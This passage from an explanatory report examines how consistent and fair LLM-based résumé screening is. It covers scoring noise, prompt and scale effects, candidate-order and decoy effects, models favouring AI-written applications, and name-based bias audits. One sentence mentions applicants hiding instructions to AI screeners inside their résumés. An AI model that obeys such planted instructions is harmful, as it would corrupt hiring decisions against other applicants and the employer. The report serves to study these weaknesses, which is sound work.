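| Applicant's long-run average | One run | Average of 4 runs | Average of 16 runs |
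|---|---|---|---|
| At the cut-off | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point above | 47% | 38% | 17% |
| 3 points above | 27% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 points above | 4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Averaging the scores from several runs reduces the number of applicants whose result depends on luck, but not to zero. An employer should set the number of runs in advance, because otherwise a recruiter could keep rescoring a file until it gets the score they want.

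Averaging does not reduce systematic error. If the PDF converter dropped SQL from Marsh's résumé and this lowered her score by 5 points in every run, averaging a hundred runs would produce a precise estimate that was still 5 points too low.

Results near the line also change most often when models judge other models' answers, a common use outside hiring. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), a pinned version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero judged which of two models had better answered each of 500 prompts. Rerunning the test changed the result (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. The result changed on 43.4% of the prompts that a separate run had scored as ties, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest winners.

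The overall score in Yorke's test moved by only about one point out of 100. Between the first two runs, 56 changes favoured one model and 49 favoured the other, so they nearly cancelled out. An employer that monitors only its average score or overall pass rate could likewise miss many changed decisions.

Yorke also ran GPT-4.1 in May and August 2026 using a model name that did not specify a version. About 19% of results changed between those runs, no more than between same-day runs of the pinned version, so there is no sign here that an update made the results less stable.

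When the output is a choice rather than a number, a system can take a majority vote instead of an average. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models choose between closely matched answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, it took 11 votes to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, because a few tasks were very unstable. At temperature zero, the two models' mean rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The main test also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the order, rather than chance, probably caused some of the flips.

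### Repeated scoring of résumés

The most detailed evidence on repeated scoring of résumés comes from *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025), which tested 13 versions of eight free chat tools in June 2025. Webster wrote three fictitious résumés: a strong one for a finance director's job, a moderate one for a human-resources manager's job, and a weak one for a senior job in fraud prevention. Each appeared under 18 names and in a control version without a name. Every tool rated each named résumé from 1 to 100 three times, in a new chat each time, and rated the control version six times.

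The table gives results for six of the tools. The standard error of measurement estimates the typical noise in one score. The last column covers the six ratings of the weak résumé without a name.

| Tool | ICC | Standard error (points) | Weak résumé: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o | 0.96 | 2.5 | 65.8 (2.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 | 6.5 | 33.3 (9.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 8.2 | 62.5 (6.1) |
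| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 3.6 | 71.8 (2.2) |
| Le Chat, Magistral | 0.29 | 5.0 | 88.8 (3.8) |
| Grok 3 | 0.08 | 3.6 | 92.0 (0.0) |

ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same ICC, but Gemini's scores were more than twice as noisy. Gemini's ICC stayed high because it also separated the three résumés much more widely, with average scores of 94.5, 77.0 and 33.3 for the control versions. An employer choosing a cut-off needs the standard error, which shows how far above the cut-off an applicant must score for rescoring to be unlikely to change the result.

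Grok, by contrast, gave the control version of all three résumés a 92 every time, so its scores were repeatable but useless for choosing between applicants. Its ICC was close to zero because its scores differed so little between files.

Scores also shifted between rounds. Webster completed the first round of ratings before starting the second, and the second before starting the third. Of 39 combinations of tool and résumé, 13 showed a statistically significant change across rounds, compared with about two expected by chance. The largest change was a 9.1-point drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for the weak résumé. Webster's data can't show whether model updates caused these shifts, but averaging four runs from the same afternoon would not remove a shift that affected all of them.

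These ICCs are probably higher than an employer would get. Webster's three résumés differed widely in quality, whereas many real applicants for one job have similar qualifications. For the same amount of noise, less variation between files means a lower ICC. On the other hand, the tools are well over a year old, and free chat services give users little control over temperature or version.

### Exams, paper reviews and explicit criteria

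Repeatability in other kinds of grading ranges from nearly perfect to very poor. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to grade 1,752 handwritten scripts from a Belgian entrance exam in mathematics. The single-run ICC was 0.99, and two runs differed on average by 1.4% of the scale.

At the other extreme, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.417 across three runs in which GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, rated 11,513 conference papers from 1 to 10 using only their titles and abstracts. In a smaller sample of 232 papers, 97% of the ratings were between 6 and 8, and 87 papers shared the top score. An editor who wanted the best 20 would have needed another way to choose among those 87, and a recruiter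 with many applicants tied at 92 would have the same problem.

For each question, the exam system gave the model a list of criteria, such as whether the student had applied a particular formula correctly, and the model answered true or false for each one. Ordinary software, rather than the model, then added up the points.

Having the model judge each criterion true or false, and having software add up the points, probably makes repeat scores more consistent. The model doesn't have to choose between a 72 and a 75, often with no basis in the instructions. Many criteria have a clear answer, so "true" or "false" has a probability close to 1, and neither sampling nor rounding is likely to change it. Answers to doubtful criteria can still change, but each affects only its own points, and an examiner can see which one changed. The model also can't make arithmetic mistakes, because the software does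 the addition.

The difference between 0.99 and 0.417 does not measure how much criteria help, because Schaus and Ronval did not test the same model with and without the criteria, and their model was newer and their task more clear-cut than Huang and Zhou's. "Knows SQL" should work well as a yes-or-no criterion for Marsh's job, but "has relevant experience" may not. Consistent answers can also be wrong. The rubrics that Roy and colleagues tested often failed to detect that a résumé lacked a required skill.

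Shorter answers may also be more repeatable. In Yorke's test, results changed on 18% to 21% of prompts when GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, but on 2% to 7% when it gave the verdict alone. This is consistent with small differences growing as the model writes, although the shorter format also left out some instructions. However, the model distinguished less between cases when it gave the verdict alone, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% under the standard criteria.

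### Disagreement between models and between people

Choosing a different model can change more decisions than rerunning the same one. In *AutoScreen-FW*, Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026) collected 1,655 résumés from a Japanese job-hunting site and had three OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3, judge each as high or low quality. The models split on 39% of the résumés. In each split, two of the three possible pairs of models disagreed, so the average pair differed on about 26% of the résumés.

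The models disagreed partly because they differed in strictness, with GPT-5.1 giving higher scores than the other two. The instructions may have contributed by telling the models not to use a fixed formula or threshold, which left each model to set its own cutoff for high quality. Some of the disagreement may also be random variation between runs of the same model.

Two models can rank people similarly and still lead to different decisions. In Zhao and Li's grading study, the scores from GPT and Qianwen had a correlation of 0.90, but GPT gave higher scores. With a pass mark of 3 out of 4 for both, GPT passed 69% of the correct answers and Qianwen only 50%. Adjusting the pass mark for each model would reduce that kind of difference, but it would not help where the models rank people differently.

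Recruiters also disagree with one another. In Lerner and Bergman's study, two recruiters gave the same yes-or-no answer on 64% of résumés, compared with about 74% for an average pair of models in AutoScreen-FW. The comparison is rough because the résumés and questions were different and neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. Webster's three recruiters, who had an average of 18 years' experience, differed in the scores they gave the three fictitious résumés but ranked them in the same order.

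The closest human equivalent of a rerun is one person judging the same file twice. Schaus and Ronval review earlier research on exam marking, which found that examiners' strictness drifts over long sessions and that an average script gets a higher mark after a series of weak ones. A model avoids the second problem if it receives each file in a separate request, but not if it receives several applicants in one list.

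Averaging also makes human scores more reliable. For the conference papers that Huang and Zhou studied, the ICC was 0.327 for a single human reviewer and 0.663 for the average of about four. Four people are much more expensive than four runs of a model, but they judge differently, so averaging their scores can cancel some of their individual biases as well as their noise. Averaging four runs of one model does not remove whatever bias the model has.

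## Effects of prompt wording, candidate order and the way an application is written

Apart from chance, Elena Marsh's result can depend on how the employer words its request, where her résumé appears in a list, and how she or her software wrote it. These effects are mostly systematic, so averaging repeated runs does not remove them.

### How the employer asks

The scale an employer chooses affects the ratings a model gives. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent models rate 11,700 texts on 16 scales. The models rated news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity, but no job applications. The scales varied in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), in whether they allowed decimals, and in whether they included negative values (−5 to 5 rather than 0 to 10, for example).

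To compare the scales, the researchers converted every score to a number between 0 and 1:

z = (score − lowest possible score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

A 4 on a 1-to-5 scale converts to 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, on a 0-to-1 scale, and a 7 on a 0-to-10 scale converts to 0.70. Changing one feature of the scale moved the converted score by 0.085 to 0.098 on average, depending on the feature. It also moved 18% to 20% of texts from one third of the scale to another.

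Rounding explains only part of this. Switching between allowing only whole numbers and allowing any number shifted scores by 0.078 even on 21-point scales, where rounding to the nearest point can move a score by at most 0.025. Some of the remainder is probably run-to-run noise, which the measure does not subtract.

Toxicity ratings were the least stable, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews. Jo and colleagues suggest this may be because toxicity runs from none to a lot, so a negative score has no obvious meaning, whereas sentiment runs between two opposites. They recommend scales without negative numbers for qualities like toxicity. Suitability for a job also runs from none to a lot, so the same advice probably applies. Giving the models a detailed rubric barely changed the scale's effect. An employer that moves from a 0-to-100 scale to a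 1-to-5 scale therefore can't convert its old cut-off by arithmetic and should set a new one using trial files.

Rewording the instructions seems to matter less, at least on average. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, which used pairs of résumés with a known right answer, reports results for two rewordings of its prompt. The one written by a language model changed the results little. The one written by a human lowered criterion validity by 0.06 on average and raised discriminant validity by 0.07, which is what would happen if the models abstained more often.

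Differences between groups can also persist when the prompt is reworded. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in anonymised résumés, tested whether its results depended on an instruction to use the full range of scores and be precise. Four smaller models rescored 4,100 résumés without that instruction, and again with a line saying that identical candidates should get identical scores. The average gap between the best- and worst-scoring groups was 0.067 with the original prompt, 0.064 without the instruction and 0.061 with the added line. Individual applicants' scores may still have changed, since increases and decreases within a group can cancel out.

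Many prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as an experienced and fair recruiter. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tried four descriptions of the role that differed in length, flattery and instructions about unbiased decisions. The description used made no significant difference to the bias caused by an irrelevant third candidate. They tested only six occupations, so they could have missed a small difference.

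The formatting of a prompt can affect scores more than its wording. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each message begins and ends. Commercial chat services add these markers automatically, but an employer's own software can leave them out when it calls an open model directly. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compared models' scores for the same résumés with and without the markers. The small model Llama 3.1 8B gave the stronger of two candidates the higher score in 78% of pairs with the markers and 62% without them. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 58% and 29%.

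### Where a candidate stands in the list

When a model compares candidates instead of rating them individually, the order in which they appear can affect its choice. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 professions, which produced 30,690 usable decisions. Most of the models substantially favoured the candidate listed first. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", several models slightly preferred the one labelled Candidate A.

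Roy and colleagues found the opposite in four other models, which all picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. The researchers also presented sets of four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was most likely to be picked when it came last, and its chances fell as it moved towards the top.

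The quality of the candidates may determine which position has the advantage. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, sorted generated résumés for four professions into four quality levels, then had three older models compare résumés from the same level in every order. The models tended to pick the first résumé when comparing the best ones and a later résumé when comparing weaker ones. Llama 3 8B favoured the first candidate at the top two levels, while GPT-4o-mini did so only at the top one. When there were three candidates, GPT-4o-mini preferred the middle one at three of the four levels.

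This pattern could explain why Rozado's results differ from those of Roy and colleagues. Rozado's CVs were realistic professional documents written by leading models. In Roy and colleagues' pairs, at least one résumé barely met the job's requirements or fell short. But the two studies also tested different models, which could explain the difference equally well.

The effect of position may also depend on the length of the list. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which did not use résumés, found that models' choices shifted towards the start of the list as the number of options grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. A test with reversed option numbers suggested that the models were responding to the order of the options rather than to their numbers. An employer can't correct for position with a fixed bonus or penalty, because even the direction of the effect depends on the model,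 the candidates and possibly the length of the list.

### Whether order only breaks ties

A position effect would do little harm if it only decided between candidates whom the model otherwise rated equally. Yin and colleagues devised a test for this, which compares a model's choices at a temperature of zero with its choices at a temperature of 1. They sorted each preference into one of three types:

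- Robust: at zero, the model picks the same candidate in both orders, and at 1 it still picks that candidate more than half the time.
- Fragile: at zero, the order decides the choice, but at 1 the model picks one candidate more than half the time across both orders.
- Indifferent: at zero, the order decides, and at 1 the model picks each candidate half the time.

In their numerical example of a fragile preference, a model values Marsh at 5.1 and a rival at 5.0, and whoever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the first candidate always wins, which hides the model's slight preference for Marsh. If a temperature of 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first candidate's value, Marsh wins 87.5% of the time when she comes first and 37.5% when she comes second. Averaged over the two orders, she wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference.

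The researchers found real comparisons in which order hid a model's preference between two résumés. In one case, order decided the result at temperature zero, but at the higher temperature the model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other. Position can therefore make a model select the candidate it would otherwise rank lower. Order also influenced choices between male and female candidates more than their gender did. Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which order preferences and ties were comparable in size to the demographic effects.

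### Scoring in several orders

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask the model the same question with the candidates listed in different orders. With two candidates, the system asks twice, swapping their order the second time. If the model picks the same candidate both times, the system accepts the result. If it picks whoever is listed first both times, the system records a tie or sends the files to a recruiter.

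Running each pair once in random order takes half as many model runs as testing both orders, but it is less useful. Suppose that, in 100 pairs with one clearly stronger candidate, a model picks the stronger candidate in 60 pairs regardless of order and picks whoever comes first in the other 40. With one random order per pair, it makes about 80 correct choices and 20 wrong ones, and the employer can't tell which are which. With both orders, it makes 60 correct choices and gives conflicting answers on the other 40, so the employer can see which pairs depend on order. Random order is fair on average, since everyone has the same chance of the better position, but the results in those 40 pairs still depend on luck.

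Asking a model to compare two candidates once in each order at a temperature of zero can't reveal a fragile preference, because the two answers cancel out. Yin and colleagues recommend asking many times in each order at a higher temperature and counting how often each candidate wins. Valkanova and Yordanov did this with GPT-4, collecting 100 answers for each of the six possible orders of three candidates, or 600 answers for a single hiring decision.

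Trying every order soon becomes impossible, because four candidates have 24 orders but ten have 3,628,800. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method from earlier research that needs far fewer requests. The model ranks the same candidates several times in different random orders, which can substantially improve the ranking. Rotation, which moves the top candidate to the bottom of the list after each request, needs only ten requests to put each of ten candidates in each position once. However, the candidates keep the same neighbours in most of those lists, so if being listed just after a very strong candidate affects the ranking, rotation can't remove that effect.

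Comparing every pair among 100 applicants in both orders takes 9,900 requests, while rating each applicant alone takes 100, or 400 if the employer rates each one four times to reduce noise. Applicant order cannot affect these ratings because each request contains only one résumé, but the employer then has to deal with the weaknesses of rating scales.

### An irrelevant third candidate

The choice between two candidates can also depend on who else is on the list. People are more likely to choose an option when a slightly worse version of it, called a decoy, is also available. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. Valkanova and Yordanov tested for it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date.

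One of their tasks was to hire a nurse, with clinical decision-making and patient care equally important.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C (decoy) | 2 years | 5 years |

Candidate C is worse than A on both counts, so nobody should hire C, and C's presence should not affect the choice between A and B. But C is worse than B on only one count, which makes A look better by comparison. Adding a decoy like C raised the chance of selecting the candidate in A's position in all six occupations, except when GPT-4 chose a mechanical engineer. In that case, the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the candidate it resembled. The effect violates regularity, a basic rule of choice theory under which adding an option can never make an existing option more likely to be chosen.

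In the attraction effect, a candidate is chosen more often when a similar but worse candidate, the decoy, is added. The researchers averaged the results over every candidate order, so position does not explain them. Explaining the effect in the prompt, with an example and advice on avoiding it, did not reliably reduce it. For GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the candidate it resembled only when both had the same gender.

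Decoys can arise by accident, for example when a database contains both an applicant's current résumé and an outdated one. An applicant could also create one deliberately by submitting a second, weaker application under another name. Removing duplicates would deal with the first case but might not catch the second. Rating each applicant in a separate request prevents the effect in both cases, because the decoy and the real candidate are never compared directly. The experiment gave only two facts about each candidate, and newer models given full résumés might show a weaker effect or none.

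### The same facts in a different document

Order can matter within a single application too. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which models rated imaginary candidates one at a time, from 1 to 5, using a list of adjectives for each. Some pairs of candidates had the same adjectives in different orders. When their ratings differed, every model tended to give the higher rating to the candidate whose negative traits came first. This is probably because the positive traits then came last, closest to where the model began its answer.

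Real résumés differ in more than the order of adjectives. Chen and Xiao built 102 imaginary candidates for 17 occupations, using an American database of the skills and tasks each occupation involves. Each occupation had two qualified candidates, two borderline ones and two underqualified ones. The researchers then produced five versions of each candidate's résumé:

- the original, with bullet points
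- a wordier version with redundant summary language
- a version with paragraphs instead of bullet points
- a version with the smoother prose of an AI writing tool
- a version with the kind of damage that occurs when software extracts text from a file, such as lines out of order

A program checked whether each version still contained the required facts, added no unsupported skills and did not reveal how qualified the candidate was meant to be. It accepted 505 of the 510 résumés.

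Each model scored each résumé alone, so the order of candidates could not affect the scores. The researchers then compared the scores of every pair of candidates for the same occupation, first with the original résumés and then with each altered version. They counted a flip when the result changed. The table shows the share of pairs in which the better-qualified candidate scored higher, and the flip rate.

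| System | Stronger candidate scored higher | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

Even the most valid model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a different result in 29.6% of comparisons when only the presentation changed. Keyword matching was far more stable, but mainly because the altered résumés kept many of the exact phrases it searched for. It was also poor at finding the stronger candidate.

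The flip rates overstate how often one candidate overtook another, because they also count ties that appear or disappear, and a fifth of the pairs were between candidates at the same level. Chen and Xiao also report Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, which averaged 0.755 for Llama 3.1 8B. If 29.6% of pairs had swapped places outright, tau would have been about 0.41 (1 − 2 × 0.296). Many of the flips were therefore probably changes to or from a tie, and a flip can also correct a mistake.

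Chen and Xiao did not rescore unchanged résumés for comparison, so part of the instability may be ordinary noise. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* by Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), rescoring unchanged CVs altered about 30% of places on GPT-6 Luna's top-five lists and 18% on GPT-6.1 Sol's. All six models in the presentation test were small open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

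For Qwen2.5 7B, one of the small models, the flip rate was 47.2% for extraction damage, 40.4% for AI-polished prose, 38.0% for paragraphs and 25.2% for wordiness. The researchers present this breakdown only as an illustration. Extraction damage is the easiest of the four for an employer to prevent, by checking the converted text or asking applicants to enter their details in a form. Applicants have also tried to influence the result by hiding instructions to AI screeners in their résumés.

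### Applications written with AI

Many applicants now use a language model to write their applications, and employers may use the same model to judge them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether a model prefers its own writing. They took 2,245 résumés written by people before AI writing tools became common. Each began with a summary of the applicant's career (median length 50 words). They removed this summary and had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé, within a set range of lengths. The model then saw only the two summaries, in random order, and picked the stronger one.

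Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as the gap between two probabilities:

self-preference = P(model picks its own text) − P(model picks the other text)

The gap is 0% if the model picks its own summary and the human's equally often, and 100% if it always picks its own. Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, with gaps of 26% to 98%. After the researchers adjusted for writing quality, the gap for the five largest models was between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o's gap of 82% means it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human's about 9%.

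The adjustment matters because an AI-written summary may be better than the applicant's. Xu and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much authorship affected the choice when the two texts were equal in length, vocabulary, tone, grammar, similarity to the rest of the résumé and other measured features. They also had 18 people judge pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models in this part of the study tended to pick their own summary even when the human judges preferred the applicant's.

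Neither method fully separates authorship from quality, because a regression can adjust only for features that the researchers measured, and each judge saw just 30 pairs. Much of what looks like self-preference may be a preference for AI-style writing in general. After the adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own text to GPT-4o's by 12% and to Llama 3.3 70B's by 15.5%, far less than it preferred its own text to human writing. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own.

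To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five applicants, each with a human-written and an AI-written version of their application, competed for four places on each shortlist. Depending on the occupation, the versions written by the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than the human-written ones. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. The simulation held the applicants' qualifications constant but did not adjust for writing quality, so these figures include any advantage from clearer writing.

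Telling the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text reduced self-preference. So did taking a majority vote among the main model and two very small models that had little or no self-preference.

| Evaluating model | No change | Instruction to ignore authorship | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

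The vote looks more effective, but it may also be worse at picking the better candidate. Replacing the two small models with coin flips would also halve self-preference, because both flips would go against the main model a quarter of the time, whichever candidate it picked. But it would also halve the main model's ability to pick the better candidate. Xu and colleagues do not report whether the vote still favoured better summaries, so an employer should check that before adopting it.

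### What changes when everyone uses AI

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied applicants who all use AI. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for each of the same 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job advertisement, and nine of them then scored the applications from 1 to 10. The evaluators saw the CV alone, the letter alone, or both.

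The evaluators broadly agreed on which models wrote best when they saw only the letter. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, and those by Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the best writer's advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Under those conditions, DeepSeek V4 Flash favored its own letters the most, by 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference for its own. For comparison, better-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than the others on their CVs alone.

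Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. The researchers calculated what would happen if the 25 stronger candidates for a job used one model to write their letters and the 25 weaker ones used another. Adding letters pushed about 8% of the stronger candidates out of the top 25 even when all 50 used the same model. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, and a further 7.3% of the stronger candidates, or 1.8 of the 25, lost their places. With the most sensitive evaluators, this additional loss rose to about 3.2 people.

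Pagan and colleagues had every model write for the same people to separate the effect of the writing from that of the candidate. They then tested whether the writer's identity mattered beyond the style of the letter. Their measures of style, which included length, readability, tone and similarity to the job advertisement, explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did (0.910 compared with 0.911). The evaluators therefore seem to have responded to features of style that any writer could imitate. In the letter-only test, similarity to the advertisement had the largest positive association with scores. High similarity could reflect careful tailoring or mere repetition of the employer's words, and the study had no human judgements of the letters to show which.

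This suggests that Xu and colleagues' main figures overstate the effect in ordinary screening, where a model usually sees the whole application and not just a 50-word summary. In both studies, preferences among AI writers are fairly small once style is taken into account. But Xu and colleagues found the largest effect between human and AI writing, and Pagan and colleagues included no human-written letters, so it remains uncertain whether Marsh would lose much by writing her own application.

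Showing the evaluator the full CV is a sensible precaution, but its effect on bias depends on the model. On a measure based on how each evaluator ranked the eleven writers, Gemini 3.5 Flash's bias score fell from 11.2 to 6.3 when it also saw the CV, which moved it from the most biased of the nine evaluators to the least. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 10.7 to 14.9, the highest of the nine.

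## What name-based audits of hiring have found

A researcher can test whether a name affects a hiring decision by submitting the same application twice, once as Emily Walsh and once as Lakisha Washington, and comparing the responses. This kind of experiment, in which applications differ only in a sign of the applicant's identity, is called a correspondence audit. Economists used it on human employers long before anyone used it on language models.

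### Field experiments on employers

In the classic study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a distinctively Black name on one of each kind and a distinctively white name on the other. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the résumés with Black names and those with white names were equally good on average.

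Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé also helped white applicants more, raising their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%. The rate for Black applicants rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, which contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. A fifth of the companies were responsible for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women did equally well on average because companies that favoured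 men offset companies that favoured women.

Language models allow a stricter test. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send employers different résumés and compare averages, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. A model that judges each résumé in a separate request has no access to the other version, so a researcher can submit the same résumé under two names and see which individual decisions change.

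### What a name signals

Besides race and sex, a name can suggest a person's education, income, citizenship and, because names go in and out of fashion, age. Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that employers might be reacting to social class, so they looked up how educated the mothers of children with each name were. They found little relationship between the mothers' education and the callback rate for a name. This is some evidence that the employers in their experiment weren't reacting to class, but a language model might.

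A name can also fail to signal what the researcher intends. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked 30 people in Chicago about each one. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but that many people did not perceive that way.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* tested whether four models could identify the racial or ethnic group behind 504 applications, each containing a name and other clues. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants at least 98.5% of the time, but the white applicants only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Some of the difference in results between "Black" and "white" applications in a name-based audit may therefore arise because the "Black" applications signal the applicant's group more clearly.

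Models can also favour particular names regardless of group. Yin and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, or 64%. In an audit that used one name for each group, a preference like this could easily look like racial bias. Using many names for each group reduces the risk.

### How to measure a gap

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested more models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* than any of the other audits did. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their first and last names. They showed each model one applicant at a time and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

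GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, judged 24,024 pairs of applicants and gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of them. Of the other 1,396 pairs, the applicant with the white name got the only yes in 953, and the applicant with the Black name got it in 443.

The discordant pairs are enough to calculate the callback gap. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which both applicants got a yes, *b* the number in which only the white name did, *c* the number in which only the Black name did, and *n* the total. White names received *a* + *b* callbacks and Black names received *a* + *c*, so *a* cancels out:

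gap = ((a + b) − (a + c)) ÷ n = (b − c) ÷ n = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212

The gap is 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain it. If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip, and about 698 would favour each group. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

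χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for using whole numbers, and without it the result is 186.3. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of about 186 almost rules out chance as the explanation.

The test assumes the pairs are independent, but four pairs shared each job advertisement. Gao and colleagues therefore also recalculated the gap 2,000 times from random samples of whole advertisements. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the conclusion holds.

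The OpenAI model GPT-oss-120b had a gap of only 0.16 points, which could be chance, yet it gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7%. The gap was small because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Some of those changes may reflect preferences for particular names, and others may be noise. Gao and colleagues treated answers at a temperature of zero as repeatable, so they did not measure how often a model would change its answer to an identical file.

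### Small gaps and the four-fifths rule

American regulators' four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio depends on how many people advance as well as on the size of the gap:

impact ratio = 1 − (gap ÷ higher selection rate)

GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91% of applicants, including about 92% of those with white names and 90% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.98, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. A gap of 2.12 points would fail the rule only if the higher selection rate were below 10.6% (2.12 ÷ 0.2). The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study had a gap only a point larger, but their ratio was 0.67 because they called back so few applicants.

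The same gap looks worse when measured by rejections. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 8% of white names and 10% of Black names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. If employers used the model to screen a million applications from Black applicants, the gap would mean about 21,000 fewer callbacks for those applicants.

Only one result in Gao and colleagues' study fails the four-fifths rule, and it favours women. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, advanced 25% of applicants overall, and its rate for women was 5.80 percentage points higher than for men. It advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79.

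### Audits from 2024 and 2025

In an early audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. They added names to 554 résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each description, they took the most similar 10% of résumés and tested whether each group was fairly represented among them. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had an advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%.

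These percentages count tests, so they do not show how large the advantage was. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data to measure its size in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. For one of the models, GritLM, they compared white men with Black men in shortlists of 50 people. The impact ratio averaged 0.763 and was below 0.8 in 55% of cases. It ranged from 0.042 to 1, so the average is a poor guide to any single vacancy.

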